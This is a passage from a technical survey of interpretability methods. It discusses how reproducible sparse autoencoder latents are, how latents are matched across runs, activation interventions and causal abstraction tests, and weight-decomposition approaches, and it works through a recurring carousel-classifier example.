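Song and colleagues argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a goal in designing SAEs. If latents come back, other researchers can check a finding and reuse its descriptions instead of starting again with every new dictionary. Their measure is the average similarity over the best one-to-one pairing:

agreement = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

Here n is the number of latents in each dictionary, aᵢ is a direction in the first dictionary, and bᵢ is the direction paired with it in the second.

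The first test of agreement between runs used artificial data with 16 planted features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. TopK SAEs had a similarity of 0.97 to the planted features, and standard SAEs had 0.63. Agreement between runs rose to about the same values, so in this setting it was a good substitute for comparing the SAEs with the planted features. The setting was favourable, though, because the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the TopK SAEs also had the correct number of active ones. By a rough calculation, 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 after the best pairing, so the standard SAEs' score was close to chance.

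For TopK SAEs on a language model's activations, the agreement was 0.80. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs more dependent on the seed than standard SAEs, but they measured the share of latents that two SAEs have in common, while the 0.80 is an average similarity. An average of 0.80 could mean that every latent had a similarity of 0.8, in which case all could count as shared, or that half had a similarity of 1 and half 0.6, in which case only half would. Both measures also depend on the model, dictionary size and amount of training, so neither result describes SAEs in general.

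Some of the disagreement between seeds may be only in the choice of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that change with the seed tend to lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). One would expect this if parts of activation space resembled the round cloud in the Gaussian example.

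A fixed threshold gives inconsistent results when two runs find the same subspace but different concepts within it. If the runs each choose a pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane, the pairs differ by at most 45°, ignoring signs. At 45°, each direction has a similarity of 0.71 to its partner, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.7. In a four-dimensional subspace, the similarity can fall to 0.5 for every pair, so all the latents would count as orphans.

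### Stability by construction

For vision networks, Fel and colleagues made SAEs more stable by limiting which directions they can learn. Their archetypal SAE first reduces the activations to 32,000 cluster centres with K-means. Each concept direction must then be a weighted average of these centres, which prevents it from pointing somewhere no real activation lies. The relaxed version also allows a small deviation:

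D = WC + Λ

C contains the centres, W the averaging weights and Λ the deviations. The table shows how well several methods with 2,000 concepts rebuilt the activations of DINOv2, and how similar each method's dictionaries were across four runs after their concepts were paired as closely as possible.

| Method | Explained variance | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 84% | 0.71 |
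| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.54 |
| Semi-non-negative matrix factorisation | 67% | 0.93 |
| Convex non-negative matrix factorisation | 55% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.93 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE recovered the same concepts across repeated runs about as consistently as the matrix factorisations did, and it reconstructed activations almost as well as the TopK SAE. This is a practical gain for anyone who wants to name concepts once and reuse the names, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts are part of the network's internal structure.

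In the code that Fel and colleagues print, the centres stay fixed during training, the deviations start at zero, and each concept starts as one particular centre. If all the runs use the same centres, they begin with the same dictionary and may stay near it. A version of this method that never changed its starting dictionary would have perfect agreement but would learn nothing beyond the clusters. A stricter test would recompute the centres from a different sample of pictures and start the weights at random.

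Fel and colleagues also measured how closely the best-matching concept aligned with each class's weight vector in a classifier's last layer, a direction the network certainly uses. For a ResNet-50 and about 32,000 concepts, the average alignment was 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.31 for a TopK SAE.

This is better evidence than stability, but the cluster centres may account for much of the result. The unrelaxed version already scored 0.59 with 512 concepts for 1,000 classes, so many classes must have had the same best concept, perhaps because their vectors share a component. The test also uses directions for whole classes, so a high score wouldn't show that "lights" or "seats" is a unit.

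In DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE separated rabbits' ears, faces and paws more clearly than a TopK SAE did. The relaxed SAE learned from patch activations, so those parts could come back in every run for the same reason ACE's parts do.

### Good scores with different concepts

A new run may also learn different concepts without becoming less useful. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction and the ability of single latents to detect known concepts were close to the 500-million-token results, but the latents themselves were much less similar. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agreed, and "shared" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

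| Training tokens | Standard SAE: same partner | Standard SAE: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Two-thirds of the BatchTopK latents had an agreed partner after 5 million tokens, but almost none closely resembled it. Having an agreed partner may be weak evidence that two latents represent the same concept. In one pair from a standard SAE, the smaller run's latent responded to the word "average" and its partner responded to mathematical formatting.

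Even these figures may make the SAEs look more consistent than they are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries (2782 in one pair). With thousands of latents, that is very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with a published collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Those SAEs all started from the same seed, which probably helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers.

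More data made the latents more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a run on part of the data will eventually find the same features as a run on all of it, but they have to assume that the features are identifiable and that training finds the best solution. More data can't remove an ambiguity like the one in the Gaussian example.

For the carousel, a list could therefore pass tests of the information and dependence claims in every run while naming different concepts each time.

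### Explanations that change with the pictures

The seed is only one source of variation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same network, a ResNet-18 that recognised types of scene, using two different collections of labelled pictures, ADE20K and Pascal.

One explanation predicted the network's answers from a weighted list of labelled concepts. For a hockey arena, the top concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labels came from the ADE20K dataset, but plaything and road when they came from the Pascal dataset. Of 123 neurons labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different labels. One was labelled pool table with ADE20K and horse with Pascal.

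The concept directions that TCAV uses also changed. For 32 concepts that were common enough in the pictures, the directions from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, although most directions detected their concepts well within their own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections caused the change. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20K pictures.

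These results show that a list of concepts can depend on the pictures as much as on the network. ACE's carousel list, for example, came from 50 pictures, and the lights could well rank higher in a set taken mostly at night than in one taken by day. But the methods compared here use concepts that people supplied, so the results don't directly measure how stable concept discovery is. They also don't show that either explanation was wrong about its own pictures, since a network may rely on different cues in different pictures.

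### When two latents count as the same

All these comparisons depend on how researchers decide that two latents match. Cosine similarity compares the directions that the latents add to an activation. Activation similarity compares when and how strongly they fire:

activation similarity = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] · E[h₂²])

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two latents' activation values, and E is the average over all inputs. The result is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their values are always proportional.

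Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that cosine similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. One latent could fire for dim lights and another for bright lights, while both add the same direction. Their cosine similarity would be 1 and their activation similarity 0. Conversely, if poles and seats always appeared together in the same proportion, their latents could have perpendicular directions and an activation similarity of 1. Matching latents only by when they fire could therefore pair "poles" in one run with "seats" in the next, which is a serious risk for the parts of an object.

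One-to-one matching also has a problem when one run splits a latent that another run keeps whole. Suppose a "lights" latent in the first run fires with strength 1 on four pictures, two taken by day and two at night. In the second run, one latent fires on the day pictures and another on the night pictures.

| Latent | Day 1 | Day 2 | Night 1 | Night 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights (first run) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
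| Lights by day (second run) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lights at night (second run) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the original latent and either half, the average product is 0.5 and the average squares are 1 and 0.5, so the activation similarity is 0.5 / √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71. Both halves would fall below a threshold of 0.8 but above one of 0.7. Even at 0.7, one-to-one matching can pair the original with only one half, leaving the other as an orphan or with an unrelated partner. If the latent had split into three equal pieces, each would have a similarity of 0.58. The result would count as a failure to match even though the second run had kept all the information and divided it cleanly.

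Clean splits probably aren't the main reason Paulo and Belrose found so little overlap. They also allowed several latents to be matched to the same partner, and the share of matched latents hardly changed. If clean splits had been common, this should have produced many more matches, at least by direction.

Suvorikova and colleagues replace one-to-one matching with optimal transport, which can divide a latent among several partners. Each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total energy, where energy is the average squared activation. The method moves this weight from one dictionary to the other so that the average distance moved is as small as possible, with latents that fire together counted as closer. In the example with lights, half the weight would go to each of the new latents. The average distance would still be 2 × (1 − 0.71), or about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 2, so even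 a clean split adds to the measured disagreement.

In a small language model trained on children's stories, two runs each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". About 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but that made up only 55% of the second's weight. A yes-or-no match would hide this difference. However, the percentages depend on the texts and settings, and Suvorikova and colleagues say these figures don't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

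In three larger models, the rare latents that together held about 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement, while those holding the top 50% accounted for 16% to 29%. An energy-weighted average can therefore look good even when many rarer concepts fail to come back.

### Repeating the carousel explanation

ACE is best tested by varying the seed and the pictures separately. Running K-means again on the same segments with a new seed shows whether the groups depend on the starting centres. For example, if the activations for lights form a round cloud, two centres could divide it at almost any angle. But with enough restarts, K-means may find the same best division each time because of chance features of those 50 pictures, so groups that recur also need to be checked on new pictures. ImageNet has about 1,280 training pictures per class on average, enough for 25 separate sets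 of 50.

To compare two runs, one can take new carousel segments, assign each to its nearest group in both runs, and count the overlap. Since a segment either belongs to a group or doesn't, the activation similarity of two groups is the number of segments they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes. If the first run puts 100 segments into "lights" and the second puts 50 of them into "bare bulbs" and 50 into "coloured bulbs", the similarity between "lights" and each of the new groups is 50 / √(100 × 50), again 0.71. Together the new groups contain the same segments as "lights", so both runs separate the lights from everything else, but the second divides them into two concepts.

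If lights come back in 24 of the 25 sets and seats in only 10, the seats entry describes particular pictures more than it describes Inception-V3. The lights entry passes the test, but it could still come back only because ACE groups similar-looking pieces. Repeating the runs on the control with random weights is one way to check whether the stability depends on training.

ACE and CRAFT both start from pieces of pictures, so another check is to use a method that doesn't. If that method also returned "lights", the concept would be less likely to result from cutting up the pictures.

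*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting how stable SAE features are across seeds and presenting them as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true one. The same wording would suit the carousel list. When the individual concepts change but still span the same subspace, reporting the subspace without naming its axes is more accurate.

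## Testing whether the network computes with the concepts

A concept can appear in every run and disappear when the network's weights are randomized, even if the trained network never uses it. Testing whether the network uses the concept requires changing it inside the network and measuring the effect on the output. Ghorbani and colleagues added and removed segments of pictures, but removing a segment changes everything the network computes from that part of the picture. An intervention on activations leaves the picture unchanged, changes one quantity in one layer, and lets the later layers run as usual.

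### Removing, adding and swapping a concept

Let z be an activation and d a concept direction of length one, so that z · d is the amount of the concept in the activation. Three interventions are common:

- Ablation removes the concept: z′ = z − (z · d)d. A milder version, mean ablation, sets the concept to its average amount instead of zero.
- Addition, often called steering, puts in a chosen amount α: z′ = z + αd.
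- Swapping gives the activation the amount found in a second input, z₂: z′ = z + (z₂ · d − z · d)d.

Suppose the concept "lights" has the direction (1, 0), and two carousel pictures have the activations (4, 3) and (1, 5). In the first picture's activation, ablating lights gives (0, 3), adding 2 times the lights direction gives (6, 3), and replacing the lights component with the second picture's gives (1, 3).

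Lights and poles count as separate units if changing one has its own predictable effect and leaves the other's effect intact. The table applies this criterion to two imaginary networks. One has a number for lights and a number for poles, as in the example, and adds them to get the carousel score. The other has a single quantity, "piece of a carousel", whose strength is 7 in the first picture and 6 in the second. In that network, the directions discovered for lights and poles both coincide with this single quantity.

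| Intervention on the first picture | Score with separate units | Score with one shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Add 2 to lights | 9 | 9 |
| Remove lights | 3 | 0 |
| Remove poles | 4 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Swap in the second picture's lights | 4 | 6 |
| Swap in its lights and poles | 6 | 6 |

Adding lights has the same effect in both networks, so successful steering is not evidence of separate units. Changing both concepts together doesn't distinguish the networks either, but removing or swapping only one does. With separate units, removing the poles causes a 3-point drop whether or not the lights are already gone. With one shared unit, it causes a 7-point drop if the lights are still there and no drop if they are already gone.

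Separate units can still affect each other's influence in later layers, as in the earlier network with a bonus for lights above seats. It therefore helps to look at a second output that should depend on only one of the concepts, such as the score for ImageNet's flagpole class. If removing poles lowers the flagpole score and removing lights doesn't, the two concepts have different effects, however they combine in the carousel score.

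### A dictionary built from known variables

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) comes closest to testing whether SAEs split concepts more finely than a network does. It uses GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and that later heads copy the other name to the output. Three variables therefore describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

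From these variables, Makelov and colleagues built what they call a supervised dictionary. For each value of a variable, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations of all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. The result is a vector u for that value. An activation a is then roughly the overall average plus three such vectors, and changing one variable takes one subtraction and one addition:

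a′ = a − u(old value) + u(new value)

Simple averages work here because the three variables are independent of each other in the sentences. They would work badly for carousels, because the average over pictures with lights would include the poles that usually come with them. Makelov and colleagues recommend a regression for such cases.

They compared this dictionary with SAEs in three ways:

- For rebuilding, they replaced activations with their rebuilt versions and checked whether the model could still do the task. They also took out the rebuilt part and checked whether the model failed.
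- For control, they tried to change one variable by removing or adding up to two, four or six latents. They then counted how often the model gave the same answer as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence that really had the new value.
- For interpretability, they checked how well a simple description, such as "the repeated name is John", matched the sentences on which a latent fired.

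In the control test, an algorithm chose the best latents for each sentence without considering what they meant, so an SAE couldn't fail merely because its concepts were unfamiliar to people.

With the supervised dictionary, replacing a single vector gave over 80% agreement, except for the repeated name. The model often gave the right answer for that name without any edit, so the test showed little there. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the other name, but they needed more edits. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more edits, which sometimes replaced nearly the whole rebuilt activation.

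Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs with random, fixed directions on the task's sentences. These were much worse for controlling the model than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences. Similarly, frozen dictionaries had lower editing scores in one layer of Gemma. Learned directions evidently capture something the model uses, though they don't match the three variables one to one.

### Split concepts and hidden concepts

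The order of the names can take only two values, so two latents would be enough to represent it. In one attention head in layer 10, the SAEs regularly used ten or more. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same order. The groups hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning.

The supervised dictionary could change the order with a single replacement, so the later layers respond to one quantity that all these latents share. This is good evidence that the SAE made the split, but it isn't conclusive, because the model might also respond to finer differences that the test didn't measure. Makelov and colleagues say that splitting isn't necessarily a failure, since the shortest description of the activations may not include the order.

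Their follow-up checks suggest that the training objective favours splitting. The extra latents resembled each other across random seeds and datasets more than chance would predict, so they weren't just noise. Makelov and colleagues also studied artificial activations that formed two round clouds, one for each value of a binary variable. With enough latents, an SAE with suitably chosen random directions had a lower total loss than the seemingly ideal SAE, which has two latents, one per cloud. This held for any weight on sparsity, even with unlimited data.

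The same attention head also showed that a dictionary can lack a concept the model uses. When Makelov and colleagues removed each name, the effect on the output was about equal. Yet over a wide range of settings, the SAEs found latents for many of the non-repeated names but few of the repeated ones. The vectors for the non-repeated names were slightly longer, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that this was keeping the SAEs from finding the repeated ones. As they subtracted a larger fraction of the longer vectors from the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names.

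If the lights in a carousel produce slightly larger activations than the seats, an SAE could find the lights but miss the seats, even if the seats matter just as much. This error would be different from splitting, and a reader couldn't detect it from the list. However, the evidence comes from one task in one small language model, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs thoroughly.

Later studies found splitting in wider settings, including Leask and colleagues' comparison of SAEs of different sizes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. When they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion, and a further check indicated that the new latents were pieces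 of old ones. Because the model's actual variables weren't known, this comparison shows that latents split in larger dictionaries, but not whether the split or unsplit latents are closer to what the model uses.

### When an account of the computation is right

A list of concepts is only part of an explanation, because it doesn't show how the network combines them. Causal abstraction is a standard for judging a complete explanation, which consists of variables and steps that lead from the input to the answer, and a mapping from each variable to part of the network's activations. The explanation is right if replacing a variable's value with its value from another input always gives the same answer as making the corresponding replacement in the network's activations.

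Suppose a proposed explanation is that a network answers "carousel" when it detects both lights and poles. One picture shows poles without lights and another shows lights without poles, so the answer for both is "not a carousel". If the value of "lights" is copied from the second picture to the first, the explanation predicts "carousel". To test this, researchers copy the matching component of the network's activation for the second picture into its activation for the first. If the network then answers "carousel", which it would not do for either picture alone, its answer matches the prediction.

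Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two answers agree. Distributed alignment search, a common method for finding the mapping, trains a reversible transformation of the activations to maximize this share. The network's weights don't change. After the transformation, each variable has its own set of coordinates, whose values can be swapped between inputs.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

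The choice of transformation turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one;
- no layer loses information about the input;
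- every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer;
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

These conditions are fairly realistic. The result is less surprising given how much a complicated transformation can compute. If every input has its own activation, the transformation can recover the input from it, compute the algorithm's variables and produce an activation that leads to the required answer, so the network contributes little more than an encoding of the input.

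In experiments, such mappings worked even on networks that hadn't learned the task. Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family on a version of the task with two names, using an algorithm whose one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a complicated transformation, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. The two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, could also match it, though less well. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a complicated enough transformation gave nearly perfect agreement from the start of training onward.

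One reply is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, which the proof doesn't cover. On the 410-million-parameter model, these came close to perfect agreement only after full training, and their success roughly followed the model's progress on the task. But allowing only linear transformations assumes that networks represent concepts linearly, which is part of what such a test might be meant to establish. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly, and say that nobody has a principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

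Testing the mapping on new inputs can also reveal whether it, rather than the network, is performing the computation. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, agreement was low. This check is also imperfect, because in their other experiments the mappings did work on new inputs.

The carousel list is less vulnerable to this problem because ACE's concepts are single directions, found from groups of segments without training on swaps. If swapping along such a direction gives the predicted output, a complicated mapping can't be the reason.

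### Several accounts that pass

More than one explanation can pass strict tests, even for a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They chose a network with only two hidden layers of three neurons each so that they could search for every explanation of a given kind. A network can compute "exclusive or" as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

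They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute the function without the rest, and found 85 that do so perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that assigned logic gates such as "and" or "or" to its neurons and agreed with its activations. They then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be located. They found 159 mappings with perfect agreement on swaps, including some for each algorithm.

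Most of these explanations contradict each other, because they differ in the intermediate steps or in where those steps occur. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700.

Fewer rival accounts might fit a real classifier. "Exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, so two accounts can disagree on few swaps. Training a network on several functions at once also reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease was no longer significant beyond four functions. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. These results show that one account passing a swap test is weak evidence against the others, though they don't show how many accounts would fit Inception-V3.

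In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements, such as a causal reason for everything an explanation leaves out. They also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. That view is reasonable for someone who wants to change a model's answers, but it doesn't support the claim that lights and poles are separate units of the network, because an incompatible explanation might predict and control the behaviour equally well.

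A better response is to write down the rival accounts and choose swaps for which they predict different results. For example, if one account proposes separate units and the other proposes one shared unit, swapping only the lights can distinguish them.

### Effects that the intervention creates

An intervention can produce an activation that never occurs in normal use, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the concept. Suppose a network computes a score by adding its activations for lights and poles, and the lights activation never fell below 2 in training. A later layer also subtracts 10 × (1 − lights) whenever the lights activation is below 1. A carousel picture with activations (4, 3) scores 7. Setting the lights to 0 should lower the score to 3, but the later layer makes it 3 − 10 = −7, so the lights seem to contribute 14 points rather than 4. Replacing the 4 with a 2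 from a picture of a dimmer carousel gives a score of 5, which is the expected drop of 2.

Bushnaq and colleagues may have found a real case. Their language model gave a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 at the end of a short mathematical expression. Within the part of the network involved in this prediction, they removed all but one of the components that wrote the last attention layer's output, and the probability fell only to 0.498. Removing the remaining component essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this component mainly keeps activations at their usual size and has no sophisticated role in the computation. Someone looking only at the size of the effect would have called it the most important part of the bracket mechanism.

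Swapping is safer than removal because each amount comes from a real input, but the combination can still be unusual, such as night-time carousel lights in a picture taken at noon. An important result is worth repeating with smaller changes to check that the effect shrinks accordingly.

Another fault can occur even when the direction seems to track the concept well. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first indicates whether the picture has lights, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 in every real picture, but later layers would add it to the carousel score if it were nonzero. A picture with lights has the activation (4, 0), and one without has (0, 0). A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71), which lies halfway between the two axes.

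The picture with lights has a value of about 2.8 along this direction, and the picture without lights has a value of 0. Swapping the larger value into the picture without lights gives (2, 2), which raises the carousel score by 2. This increase comes entirely from a pathway that is normally unused, so the test gives misleading evidence that the network uses lights. Copying the whole activation, (4, 0), would have left the score unchanged. A partial swap that has a larger effect than the full swap is therefore a warning sign, although other components in a real network could also cancel part of the full swap's effect.

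Researchers have disagreed about how serious this is. Méloux and colleagues report that a group including Makelov warned that interventions through such dormant pathways can misrepresent a network's mechanism. The developers of distributed alignment search replied, among other things, that the explanations still predict and control behaviour. Both sides can be right because they have different goals, but the warning matters more when the question is whether a network normally computes with a concept.

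### Taking the weights apart

Some researchers have begun to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Decomposing the weights also avoids having to choose a replacement value for an activation.

The method of Bushnaq and colleagues builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). A layer's weights form a matrix W, which turns the layer's input into its output. The method writes this matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

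W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how much of the direction v is in the input and writes that amount along the direction u. The remainder, Δ, makes the sum exact. For every input, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. Training aims to keep the number of needed pieces small and the model's output nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or fully removed. The method checks random combinations and searches for the most damaging ones.

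This last requirement discourages splitting. Suppose a layer writes 4 units whenever it detects lights. A decomposition might replace this mechanism with one piece for lights by day and one for lights at night, each writing 4 units and each marked as needed only at its own time of day. But both pieces read the same lights direction, so both respond to every picture with lights. If the night piece is left in place, a daytime picture with lights gets 8 units instead of 4, so the output changes and the split fails. An SAE doesn't face this test, because its inactive latents contribute nothing.

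Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They ran it with four different numbers of available pieces, the largest eight times the smallest. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the quality of the results hardly changed. This is good evidence that spare capacity doesn't cause splitting in this method, though it does in transcoders. But the constant number doesn't by itself show that the pieces are the model's own units.

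Some direct evidence on separate effects comes from the bracket prediction. Removing one of two pieces lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Much of the probability shifted to other closing symbols, so the effect was fairly specific. In log-odds, the single removals lowered the prediction by about 1.9 and 1.3, and the joint removal lowered it by 3.2, almost exactly their sum. Each piece therefore kept its effect when the other was gone, as the criterion requires. But this is one prompt, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the two pathways are partly connected.

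Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also changed some other predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples was better at producing the face and changed other predictions less. They say they picked a favourable case, so the result shows that such edits are possible but does not show that the pieces are generally separate.

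The weights provide a partly independent criterion. The pieces have to add up to the real weights, and every combination of them is a possible version of the original network, whereas an SAE or transcoder can carry out computations that the original network could not. But *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a weight matrix usually has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't show which parts the model uses on real inputs. The method has to learn this from data, and its penalties determine what counts as a simple piece.

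The removal requirement is also only partly met. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed when an algorithm searched for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces. The change was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, where 0 means identical predictions. They don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because an algorithm can exploit tiny random effects that hardly matter otherwise, but they say it is unclear how much is enough.

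A mechanism can involve several pieces in different layers, so someone has to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues use a grouping method with a setting that trades the number of groups against their complexity, and they did not tune that setting carefully. For the carousel, one value might give separate groups for lights, poles and seats, while another might put them all into one group.

Bushnaq and colleagues leave vision models to future work. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version of their method that needs less compute because it searches only for mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. If the method works on image classifiers, those inputs could be photographs of carousels.

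### Swapping the lights on a carousel

Activation swaps are already practical for Inception-V3. The best test images would be two daytime photographs of the same carousel from the same spot, one with the lights on and one with them off. Copying the whole "mixed_8" activation from the lit picture to the unlit one shows how much the lights change the carousel score through that layer. The next step is to swap only the component along ACE's lights direction at each grid position.

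| Change in the carousel score | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| About 5 | The direction captures most of what the lights contribute |
| About 1 | The network represents the lights mostly in other directions |
| About 8 | The direction also changes something else, such as a shared "piece of a carousel" or a normally unused pathway |

A rise of about 5 supports the dependence claim for lights, but the separateness claim needs a matching test for poles. That test can compare the unlit photograph with a copy that has the poles edited out. Swapping the poles should then have about the same effect with the lights on and off, unless later layers combine the two. Scores for other classes can help tell these cases apart.

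Testing whether the network uses a concept requires measuring its outputs, not only comparing the two directions. In the earlier two-number example, the directions for lights and seats had a cosine similarity of about 0.91, so adding one unit along the lights direction would raise the measured amount of seats by about 0.91 even if the later layers never used either direction.
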